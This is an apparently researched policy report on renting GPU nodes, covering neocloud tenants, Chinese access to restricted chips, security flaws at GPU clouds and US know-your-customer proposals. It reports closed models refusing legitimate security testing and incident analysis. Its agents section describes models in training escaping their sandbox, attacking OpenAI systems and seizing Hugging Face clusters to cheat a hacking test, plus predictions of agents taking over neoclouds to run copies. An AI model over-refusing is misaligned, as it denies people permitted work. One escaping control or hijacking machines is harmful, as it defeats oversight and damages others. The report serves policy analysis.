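*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) gives a less selective view of who rents GPUs. It covers security tests of GPU clouds between April and July. Some providers separated their customers so poorly that the testers could see who else was renting. They found banks, telecoms companies, universities, research institutes, AI laboratories and one country's national intelligence agency. On one provider's monitoring system they could also read usage statistics from vLLM, so at least some customers were serving language models. Many of the GPUs were idle, which suggests that customers were keeping machines they weren't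 using while others couldn't find any.

Most of these clusters were for organisations with large budgets, such as banks, which may have little in common with someone who rents one node with a credit card. Still, the tests show that the customer in a provider's records may not be the person using the GPUs. One tenant was a well-known company that sells access to open models by the token, and others were resellers.

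The testers had a legitimate reason to want an open model. They needed working test code to show providers that known flaws affected their systems. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused to answer even simple security questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped for a while, then began to refuse too. The testers wrote most of the code by hand or with the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, although Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 also refused many requests.

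### Chinese organisations and restricted chips

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but for years Chinese organisations could legally rent the same chips through foreign clouds. A Reuters investigation in August 2024 reviewed more than 50 public tender documents from the previous year and found that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought to do so. Policy papers often cite this number, and VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI* reproduces the investigation. Four of the entities named Amazon's cloud, which they used through Chinese intermediary companies.

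The count includes attempted rentals as well as completed ones. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, planned to spend 184,000 yuan (about $26,000) on Amazon's cloud but told Reuters that it didn't go ahead. The tenders also cover more than GPUs. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, which involves no rented server. But Reuters' method would have missed most private companies, because they don't publish tenders. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, repeats Reuters' count but places the cloud services "in third-party countries", a detail that Reuters did not report.

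The known cases range from a small university purchase to thousands of GPUs.

| Organisation | What it sought or rented | Equivalent in eight-GPU nodes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | $27,996 of Amazon cloud time with A100 and H100 chips | One H200 node for about 18 days at Amazon's late-2026 price | VOA |
| University of Science and Technology of China, Suzhou institute | 500 servers with eight A100s each | 500 | VOA |
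| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | About 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia | About 290 | Tan |
| Tencent | 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider, for $1.2 billion | 1,875 | Tan |

None of these cases resembles a person renting eight GPUs for an evening. Only Shenzhen University's purchase is close in size to a single-node rental, and its tender did not specify the project. INF Tech trains AI systems for finance and science. According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia, where much of the capacity for Chinese customers is under contracts of five to seven years. A Chinese user who only wants answers from Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't need restricted chips, because Moonshot AI sells access to its models.

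### The 60% estimate

A second widely repeated figure is that rented chips could raise China's computing power by at least 60% in 2026. The think tank IAPS cites it in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on a bill that would let the US government regulate remote access to chips. The figure comes from King (2026), *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work.

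King calculated an upper and a lower bound on how much computing capacity Chinese customers rent. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies sold between 2022 and the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that US frontier laboratories use leaves 11 million, and further adjustments reduce this to about 9 million. That is the most Chinese customers could conceivably rent, and it includes all the capacity that other customers are using. The lower bound of 670,000 comes from press reports of actual Chinese rentals. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound, if the reports are accurate, but stresses that nobody knows.

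The 60% uses the lower bound, so it implies that China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI reports evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. That legal and domestic total would then be about 1.2 million, close to King's implied base, which may therefore leave out smuggled chips. But Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 were smuggled, which would raise China's total to nearly 2 million. The 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would add about a third to that total.

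ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a still larger total of 2.8 million, based on how much computing Chinese companies appear to need. The increase would then be about a quarter, although an estimate based on demand may already include some rented chips. "At least 60%" is therefore too confident. The percentage depends heavily on whether smuggled chips are counted, and the amount rented is uncertain by a factor of thirteen.

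A single node matters little to this debate. King's lower bound equals almost 84,000 nodes of eight H100s, so a government trying to slow China's training of frontier models could ignore single-node rentals unless one customer held a great many of them.

### New limits on remote access

Tan described these rentals as "perfectly legal" in May 2026, but pressure for restrictions grew over the summer. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips abroad, after the release of Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that by early November NVIDIA was imposing a "51% non-Chinese quota" on its overseas cloud partners. Days later, Reuters reported that some Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve capacity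 outside China before Washington acted, and that smaller AI laboratories were considering doing the same (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, AsiaOne, 2026).

In mid-November BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, announced a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) explains that data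 centres already serving such customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence, which makes the deadline 17 February 2027.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million units with about 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 nodes. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be about three times the threshold even if each counted as only one H100. A single H100 node is about 1% of the threshold, and a node of newer chips is a few per cent.

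The limit applies to a data centre or a group of linked ones, not to each customer, so a Chinese company's one-node rental counts towards the same total as everyone else's. To know how close it is to the limit, an operator has to find out where its customers' parent companies are based, even for small customers. This is much narrower than finding out who a customer is, and it doesn't help to identify an individual renter in Ohio or Berlin.

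US officials suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of helping Chinese customers get restricted NVIDIA chips. Megaspeed denies diverting chips illegally. If the suspicion is right, any customer checks it carried out would have been worth very little.

### Crime with open models

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware that used an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, to generate commands for infected computers. The malware sent its requests to a service hosted through Hugging Face, so the attackers didn't need to rent a GPU. The model has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek-V3, and would not have needed a full node anyway. Investigators identified the model from its name in the malware's code.

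Confirming a similar case on a rented node would be much harder. When someone misuses a closed model, its developer has records of the conversation and the account, and can publish a report on both. No developer has these records when the model runs on a rented node, and the provider's billing records look the same for a criminal as for someone testing a coding agent. A victim usually can't tell from a fraudulent email or a piece of malicious code which model wrote it, let alone where that model was running.

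An investigator who already has a suspect can find more evidence, for example by seizing a computer with login details for a rented server. But the police report may still mention only the fraud or the break-in, because prosecutors rarely need to prove which language model a defendant used.

For these reasons, a lack of public reports would be weak evidence of how often such abuse happens. Cost is a better reason to think it has been uncommon so far. A scammer who wants convincing emails can use a small model on one cheap GPU, or a hosted service for a few cents, and has no reason to pay $42 an hour for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The full-size models are more useful for difficult hacking, where a stronger model makes a difference. Probably far fewer people attempt such hacking than run scams, but they can do more damage.

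### Agents that obtain computing power

AI agents could also become customers. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, found that agents could rent servers from cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is now many generations old, so the result is a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

A more recent case involved no rental. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was training took control of Hugging Face's computers. Nanos and colleagues reconstruct the events from the two companies' accounts. The models were working on security tasks without internet access, and on 26 May they got online by attacking one of OpenAI's internal systems. They began attacking Hugging Face on 9 July and two days later had administrator control of several of its clusters, the groups of machines that run its services.

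Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on 13 July, and announced it without knowing who was responsible. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with Claude, which refused, so they used GLM-5.2, an open model that fits on one H200 node. OpenAI discovered the break-in on 19 July while reviewing its own records, and publicly identified its models as the attackers two days later. So even a technically strong victim with full access to its own logs could not identify an AI attacker before the developer came forward. If the attacker were an open model on a rented node, there might be no developer able to identify it.

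OpenAI concluded that the agents had gone to extreme lengths to get the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They weren't looking for GPUs or trying to run copies of themselves, but the incident is relevant to rented computing because it shows that agents can take over another company's machines without anyone telling them to. An identity check at sign-up could not have stopped them, since they never signed up for anything.

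### Weak security at neoclouds

Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 GPU cloud providers. They looked only for already published flaws, some more than three years old, and still found what they called "quite a few dead simple vulnerabilities". Some providers exposed information about other customers. In the worst case, the testers combined several weaknesses to run their own code in another customer's environment, though they demonstrated this only between two accounts they controlled. Another tenant on the same system was a company selling open models by the token, and its users' prompts could have been exposed.

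The testers reported their findings to every provider. Before publication, they either checked the fixes themselves or received written confirmation of them. Some providers were slow to respond or openly hostile. The testers knew of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, as many large technology companies do.

These results don't give a failure rate for the industry. The article leaves most of the providers unnamed and doesn't say how many had each problem. The 25 providers are less than 8% of the 323 that Nanos and colleagues counted in their September review, and companies that rent out only single machines got lighter testing. SemiAnalysis earns money from advising on and rating this market, so it has some interest in making security seem urgent. But the findings are specific, and the providers' repairs are good evidence that the flaws were real.

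For someone renting one node, the risk depends on how the provider separates customers. The testers found that platforms relying only on containers were much less secure than those that put each container inside a virtual machine. On several platforms, they broke out of their container into a virtual machine and did not try to go further. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai rent out containers, so this difference matters more there than at Lambda. A renter who takes all eight GPUs usually has the server to themselves, but may still share storage, networks and management systems with other customers. A law firm that rents a node to keep its documents away from a model company therefore relies on the security of a provider it may know very little about.

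On 1 September, two days after the security article came out, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that when agents next escape control, "they'll try taking over a neocloud to run more copies". Sutskever, who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, urged neoclouds to strengthen their security greatly and asked companies with strong cybersecurity models to help them.

This prediction comes from a short social media post, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a different aim. But those agents did gain control of clusters, and the neocloud tests found flaws that an attacker could exploit without discovering anything new. An agent that wanted to run an open model would find the weights on Hugging Face, and most of the largest open models fit on a single H200 node. Running copies of a closed model would be harder, because the agent would first have to steal the weights. The frontier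 laboratories do rent from neoclouds, but according to Nanos and colleagues they generally rent whole machines and limit the access of the provider's staff.

A stolen node might soon be noticed if a paying customer was using it, but many of the rented GPUs the testers saw were idle. The provider's own engineers would be best placed to notice, since a takeover creates no new customer to check.

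## Legal texts: which rentals the US know-your-customer rules would reach

US regulations do not generally require a cloud company to find out who rents its servers. The Commerce Department proposed such a requirement in January 2024, and nothing in the official record shows that it became final. The proposed rule would cover a foreigner who rents a single node but exempt most Americans. Its AI provisions would cover training a model but not running one.

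### Two executive orders

The idea of identity checks for cloud customers comes from *Executive Order 13984*, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. The order is about hacking and does not mention AI. Foreign attackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could get the records. Foreign resellers, which buy capacity from an American provider and sell it on, made the attackers even harder to trace.

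The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who opens an account. It also authorised "special measures" that would let the Secretary ban or restrict accounts for particular foreigners or a whole country if there were reasonable grounds to link them to cyberattacks.

Commerce took three years to propose the rule. It asked for ideas in September 2021, received 21 comments, and published its proposal on 29 January 2024. In October 2023, before the proposal was published, President Biden extended the project to AI with Executive Order 14110. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) presented the order as a further step in the national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. The order required Commerce to mandate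 a report whenever a foreign person used an American provider's servers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and to make American providers responsible for identity checks by their foreign resellers.

President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025 but left in place his own Order 13984, which still provides a basis for identity checks by American providers. The training reports were based on Order 14110, so Commerce would probably need a new order before it could finalise them. The checks by foreign resellers also came from Order 14110, but Order 13984 might be enough to support them because it calls for verifying any foreign "sub-lessee".

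### Customer identification

*Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, divides the proposal into two duties, running a Customer Identification Program and reporting certain AI training. The identification duty is much broader than the reporting duty. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), applies it to any service that provides processing, storage, networks or similar resources on which customers can run software they choose. This includes free trials, virtual machines and whole servers.

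A rented GPU node clearly fits this definition. The rule sets no minimum size or price, so a foreign student who rents one cheap GPU for an hour would need the same kind of check as a company renting a thousand nodes. A hosted API that only answers prompts appears to fall outside the rule, because its customers can't install anything on it. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition was vague enough to cover virtually any online service that lets users enter information. This is a fair complaint about borderline products, since Commerce included proxy services and content delivery networks, but it makes little difference to GPU rental.

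Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect:

- a full legal name, or a business name
- an address and the places from which the customer will use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with dates and times.

The provider would then verify the customer's identity, using documents, other sources or both. It could allow restricted use of the account during the check. If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. The provider would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

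Order 13984 listed national identification numbers among the details to record, but Commerce left them out because it judged that verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary for establishing identity. A foreigner renting a GPU would therefore give less information than someone opening an American bank account, who must provide a date of birth and an identification number. It would still be more than GPU companies publicly require now. Commerce believed that many providers already collected the information it listed, but Vast.ai lets customers leave out their names.

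Commerce estimated that a provider would need about 274 hours to understand the rule and set up its program, then 91 hours a year to update and certify it. The initial work would be negligible for Amazon but would take a one-person business almost seven weeks full-time. The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. Wilful violations could lead to a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

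A provider that runs a program to detect and respond to abuse could also apply for an exemption from verifying the identity of its foreign customers. Commerce would consider whether the program was good enough, whether the provider helped police investigations and whether it joined an industry group for sharing data on threats. An exempt provider would still have to report AI training. Abuse detection is better suited to finding a server that is sending out attacks than a customer who asks a language model harmful questions, because the provider doesn't normally see the prompts.

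### How the rule treats Americans

The proposal defines a "US person" as a US citizen or permanent resident, an entity organised under US law, or anyone located in the United States. An American living in Berlin and a German tourist in Ohio are both US persons. Once a provider establishes that a customer and any beneficial owners are US persons, the rule no longer applies to their account.

The text is inconsistent about how a provider should establish that a customer is a US person. In its introduction to the rule, Commerce wrote that providers would not have to verify the identity of customers who are US persons. The regulation itself requires "reasonable due diligence to ascertain the true identity" of anyone who claims to be one. A later paragraph exempts an account if the provider, using the same procedures it uses for foreigners, "verifies" that the customer is a US person.

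A cautious provider might therefore ask everyone for documents, while another might accept a US billing address and a US IP address. The Commerce Department asked the public whether the information on its list would let providers identify foreign customers. The rule would probably have led to some checks on Americans, but it did not clearly require providers to look at their passports.

### Reports on AI training

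An American provider would have 15 days to report a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result in" the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer, give the training run's dates and estimated number of operations, and describe how the customer protects the model's weights. Foreign resellers would have to send the same information to the American provider, which would pass it on.

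The proposal defines training as any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power. This covers fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new data, but not inference, because answering questions doesn't change the model's weights. The proposal doesn't require providers to report inference, even if they know which model the customer is running.

The duty applies only when the provider has "knowledge" of the training. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that this includes awareness that the training is highly probable, which investigators can infer from wilful blindness. The definition comes from export-control law. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes an export-control case against Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design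 software. The government said Cadence had "reason to know" that a customer was an alias for a blacklisted Chinese military university. Cadence pleaded guilty and faced combined penalties of $140 million.

A company that rents out nodes through a web page would rarely have such evidence about a customer. But its annual certification to Commerce would still have to describe the tools it uses to detect reportable training runs.

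The proposal also leaves unsettled which models count. It covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.3, with about 753 billion parameters and strong results on hacking tests, is an obvious candidate. But Commerce left the exact technical conditions to later "interpretive rules", and the proposal sets no numerical threshold for computing power.

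### How far one node is from the thresholds

Order 14110 set provisional thresholds, to apply until Commerce chose its own. A model met them if its training took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. The cluster's machines also had to be in one data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

An H200 can perform about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second in a 16-bit format. For a node of eight:

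speed of the node = 8 × 0.99 × 10^15 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 operations per second

nodes needed for the cluster threshold = 10^20 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 12,600

time to reach the training threshold = 10^26 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 1.3 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 400 years

At RunPod's November price, those 400 years would cost nearly $150 million. The calculation also assumes that the GPUs always run at maximum speed, which real training never achieves. Order 14110 did not specify a number format, so the calculation could instead use 8 bits, at which H200s are twice as fast, but the node would still need 200 years.

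The threshold is high enough to exclude some very large models. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each. At six operations per active parameter per token, a common rule of thumb, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on rented American servers, the provisional conditions would not have required a report.

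It is unclear from the order's wording whether the operations used to train the original model count towards the total for fine-tuning. The cluster threshold excludes a single node either way. Commerce could have set different conditions in its interpretive rules, and a lower threshold might have covered some fine-tuning on one node.

No plausible threshold based on total operations would identify harmful inference, because someone looking for a flaw in a hospital's software might need a node for only one evening. In Lambda's test of V4-Pro, a busy B200 node handled about 4,600 tokens per second, counting prompts and answers. At roughly two operations per active parameter per token, that node would take about 7,000 years to reach 10^26 operations.

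### The rule's status in December 2026

The Code of Federal Regulations is the best place to check whether the proposal became law. Commerce planned to add it to part 7 of Title 15, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Redesignation of Regulations for Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services* (July 2024) moved the part 7 regulations to part 791, so a final rule would most likely appear there.

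The eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, lists four subparts of Part 791 in *Information and Communications Technology and Services Regulations*: general provisions, procedures for reviewing transactions, enforcement rules and restrictions on connected vehicles. None covers identifying cloud customers. Commerce had intended to put the cloud rules in subpart D, which instead contains the vehicle restrictions. The eCFR's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* gives 16 July 2026 as the date of the latest amendment to Title 15, so the proposal was not in force by then.

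Commerce could in theory have issued a final rule in the months since, but it expected to give providers up to a year to comply, so a rule published after mid-July would probably not bind them yet.

Other official documents give no sign that one was coming. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year names three priority rules for the Bureau of Industry and Security, on AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's summary of the department's 2026 agenda, does not list the cloud rule as pending, completed or withdrawn. It covers only rules affecting international trade, so the omission is weak evidence. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, also describes the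 rule as proposed, but it relies on a copy collected in March 2025.

The proposal therefore seems dormant. Commerce could revive it, but after nearly three years and the revocation of Order 14110, it would have good reason to ask for public comments again.

### Four renters of one H200 node

Four examples show the differences under the proposed rule. In each, a person rents one H200 node, and the first three people use RunPod, an American company.

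| Renter | Identity check | Training report |
|---|---|---|
| A US resident running DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Only enough to establish that the customer is a US person | No |
| A person in Germany running DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes, normally before the account opens | No |
| A person in Germany fine-tuning a large model | Yes, normally before the account opens | Not under Order 14110's provisional thresholds; possible under stricter ones |
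| A person in Germany renting from a foreign reseller or marketplace | Depends on who owns and sells the computing power | Depends on the same facts, and only for training |

Under current regulations, the provider has no general duty to check identity in any of the four cases. If Commerce finalised the rule, the US resident's position would change least. That person could use the same model for the same purpose as the renter in Germany without the provider necessarily seeing any proof of identity. This follows from the purpose of Order 13984, which was aimed at foreign attackers, but it makes the rule poorly suited to addressing concerns about open-weight models, because an American can misuse one just as easily.

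The German renter running V4-Pro would have to identify themselves, but the provider would not learn what they did with the model. The identity check would help investigators who later traced an attack to that account. Fine-tuning the model could also require a report, but one node is far too small to reach the only thresholds the government has ever set.

The outcome for the fourth renter depends on the seller. If a foreign reseller buys its capacity from an American provider, the provider must ensure the reseller has its own identification program. If the provider learns that the reseller has failed to meet this requirement, it must take steps to close the reseller's account, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knows the problem hasn't been fixed. A foreign company renting out its own servers in its own country has no such duties.

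The definitions leave unclear whether the rule would reach American companies' foreign subsidiaries. Commerce wrote that a foreign subsidiary is not a "US IaaS provider", so it would not need a program on that ground. But the rule also covers computing products owned by a US person. If an American parent owns the servers and its Irish subsidiary sells access to them, the subsidiary looks very much like a foreign reseller.

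The GPU provider would verify a foreign company that rents nodes and sells access to a model by the token. But the rule probably wouldn't cover that company's own users, since they buy answers from a model and can't run their own software.

### Marketplaces whose hosts own the machines

The rule defines a provider as a US person that "offers" computing infrastructure, and a customer as anyone who contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account. The definitions do not mention marketplaces, but renters on Vast.ai, an American company, open their accounts with the platform. The most natural reading is therefore that Vast.ai is the provider and would have to verify the identities of its foreign renters.

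That reading is weaker if the platform's terms make each rental a contract between the host and the renter. The platform could then argue that it only introduces the two and processes the payment. In that case the host would be offering the machine, and whether the rules applied would depend on the host's location. A host in Czechia would not need a written identification program, but a host in Ohio with one server would, even though the platform holds all the information about the renter.

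Whether the rule covers a rental may also depend on where the machine is. The identification duty applies to US providers of US products, which the rule defines as products owned by a US person or operated in the United States. A Czech host's server in Czechia meets neither condition. Vast.ai could argue that it therefore has no duty for that rental, while Commerce could argue that the product is Vast.ai's own service, not the server. Both arguments are reasonable, and the same renter could fall inside or outside the rule depending on which machine they chose.

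RunPod's Secure Cloud is a simpler case. Partners run the data centres, but RunPod sells the capacity to customers, and Commerce proposed to treat US resellers as providers. A company that only resells could adopt its supplier's identification program if the two agreed. A similar provision making marketplaces responsible for every rental they arrange would remove most of the uncertainty. It would also relieve small hosts of identity checks, which they are poorly equipped to do.

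### Bills in Congress and export controls

Congress has considered narrower and weaker measures. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Export-control law mainly governs where chips and other goods go, and the bill would extend it to foreigners who use controlled chips over the internet. If enacted, the bill would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access, and the effect on someone renting one node would depend on the regulations that followed. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, relies on voluntary reporting, so it would not require providers to check anyone.

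Existing export controls apply mainly to the companies that supply and receive chips. In May 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier, the government reminded exporters that they need a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The reminder followed some confusion over the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025. The government had announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding that rule and had stopped enforcing it, but by mid-2026 had not formally removed it from the code. Another rule from January 2025, still in force, includes a "Know Your Customer" form written for the chip manufacturing industry, which a person renting a finished GPU never sees.

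Policy has also loosened in places. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the government reviews applications to export certain chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. The November 2026 rule on remote access tightened policy, but its threshold is far above one node, and it does not require operators to verify an individual renter.

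### Rules outside the United States

Identity checks that apply only to American providers could push customers towards foreign ones. Some commenters on the 2021 notice similarly warned that the special measures might lead foreign customers to move to companies headquartered abroad. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported the customer identification requirement despite its limitations. But they advised against introducing the AI monitoring provisions until the United States had persuaded its allies to adopt complementary rules.

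The European Union has no general know-your-customer rule for cloud rental. Its AI Act regulates the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and presumes a model is in that group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An H200 node running at full speed would need 40 years to perform that many. The EU's Digital Services Act requires many online marketplaces to identify the traders who sell to consumers through them. On a GPU marketplace those traders would be the hosts, so the checks would again fall on the owners of the machines and not on the renters.

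Britain's network security regulations require larger cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents, but not to verify each customer. China's Cybersecurity Law requires users of many network services to register under their real identities, and mainland cloud companies ask customers to complete real-name verification before renting a server. These checks apply to both Chinese citizens and foreigners, whereas the American proposal would focus on people outside the United States.

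## Policy studies: whether identity checks should reach small rentals

Researchers who propose identity checks for cloud computing have mostly wanted to identify who is training the next frontier model, so their designs exclude anyone who rents a single node. Researchers studying inference have more recently questioned that exclusion, while trade associations and civil-liberties groups consider even the checks that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 too broad.

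### Designs with a high threshold

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that US providers verify customers before their total usage passes a set number of operations. They suggested starting at the amount used to train models like GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million. At RunPod's November price, $50 million would rent an H200 node for about 135 years. Providers already count chip-hours for billing and could convert them into operations without looking at customers' data. A provider would get a warning when a customer reached, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would then verify the company, its directors and its owners, and ask what the computing was for, before the customer crossed the threshold.

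They set the threshold so high partly because they expected most customers to be either far below it or well above it, leaving few borderline cases. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars also usually go through a sales team anyway. They argued that monitoring everyone would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They acknowledged that smaller models can also help with hacking or chemical weapons, but left those risks to other safeguards, such as intelligence monitoring of known actors. They did not cover inference, but called overseeing it a possible future tool.

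*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider role for providers, who would protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer used, verify customers and the general type of work they do, and cut off those who break the rules. Safety rules could apply only to customers using large amounts of computing, partly to protect privacy. Customers that large are companies, while laws such as the EU's data protection regulation mainly protect individuals. The proposal covers inference only at large scale. More computing can run more copies of a model at higher speed, which increases the potential harm if the model is dangerous, so one node matters very little by that measure.

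Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to halt dangerous training runs worldwide, a power they call a "Compute Pause Button". Large cloud companies would verify users above a compute threshold, record what they plan to build and refuse further computing to anyone unverified. They chose a compute threshold because regulators can measure computing before a model is finished, whereas tests of the model may miss unknown dangers. Experts would revise the threshold as training became more efficient. The plan is meant to prevent dangerous models from being built, so it would do little once a developer has published the weights.

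### Research on inference

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains why it is no longer safe to base training thresholds on the assumption that a model's abilities are largely fixed when training ends. A model can reason for longer or attempt a problem many times, so one trained below the threshold may perform like one trained above it. One possible fix is to keep the threshold of 10^26 operations and add a lower one, such as 10^24, for models trained to benefit from extra inference. The lower threshold would cover DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, a model trained with roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations. But it would still apply to models and would not identify the people who rent nodes to run them.

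*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) addresses inference most directly. Ansari found that the EU's AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's emerging code for frontier AI impose no duties on inference, then rated twenty ways of governing it. The technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, for example, all link requests for their hosted models to customer accounts, though Ansari doesn't count this as full KYC. The ratings don't cover open-weight models that people run themselves, where controls that depend on a hosting platform are much less effective.

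Ansari also points out that KYC for training covers a few large customers and long jobs, while KYC for inference would have to cover huge numbers of small, often automated requests. Renting a node avoids that difficulty because the customer opens one account and rents a whole machine, so a provider could check identity once, however many prompts the customer later sends.

### The case for checking every node renter

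None of these designs would fully verify everyone who rents a node able to run a frontier-class open model. Egan and Heim come closest, suggesting that "light touch KYC" could apply to all cloud customers, with thorough checks for those above the threshold.

The best argument for checking the identity of node renters is that no model company sees what they do, so only the GPU provider can check them. The best open models were also only six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skills, as measured by Epoch AI.

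A rule for node renters could be narrower than the 2024 proposal by leaving out cheap single GPUs, and broader by including Americans. The Commerce Department estimated that each check would cost $39. That would add 14% to 20% to the $200 to $270 cost of a first evening with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but about 0.1% to the cost of a month's rental.

AI agents are another reason to check small rentals. Egan and Heim wanted providers to verify that customers are legitimate legal entities, so that an AI system couldn't rent computing power to copy itself. One node can be enough to run a copy, which is far below the threshold in their main design.

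### The case for checking only the largest customers

Regulators have limited staff, and a high threshold focuses them on the few companies that could create a new and more dangerous model. Those companies can handle the paperwork, and their providers already know them. Nearly all the records from single-node rentals would probably concern harmless customers, and officials would have little basis for picking out the others. In a Carnegie Endowment study of controls on cloud computing, Tan notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security already struggles to enforce its rules on physical chips.

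One view is that governments should deal with the misuse of published models through better security. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2024) saw potential in the exemption Commerce proposed for providers with good programmes for deterring abuse. It asked Commerce to specify the minimum contents of a programme, give providers time to build one and let them contest the loss of an exemption. The think tank ITIF similarly preferred broad exemptions for companies with good security and extra duties for those that neglect it (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). These proposals concern hacking in general and would do little about someone who uses a rented server only to question a model.

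### The case against identity mandates

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) supported the aim of the 2024 rule but objected to how much personal information it would make providers collect. Foreign visitors can get American driving licences, so a licence doesn't prove that someone is a US person. Providers would therefore tend to ask for passports or green cards, and keep copies to show auditors. Those copies would attract hackers, and a leak could be especially harmful to journalists and dissidents. CDT also thought it disproportionate to keep every foreign customer's details for two years after an account closes, when very few of them will have done anything wrong.

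The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition, 2024) focused on cost. One member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification programme. The coalition also cited a survey in which each KYC review took banks 31 to 210 days and cost them $500 to $4,500. At those prices, a check would cost more than renting an H200 node for an evening.

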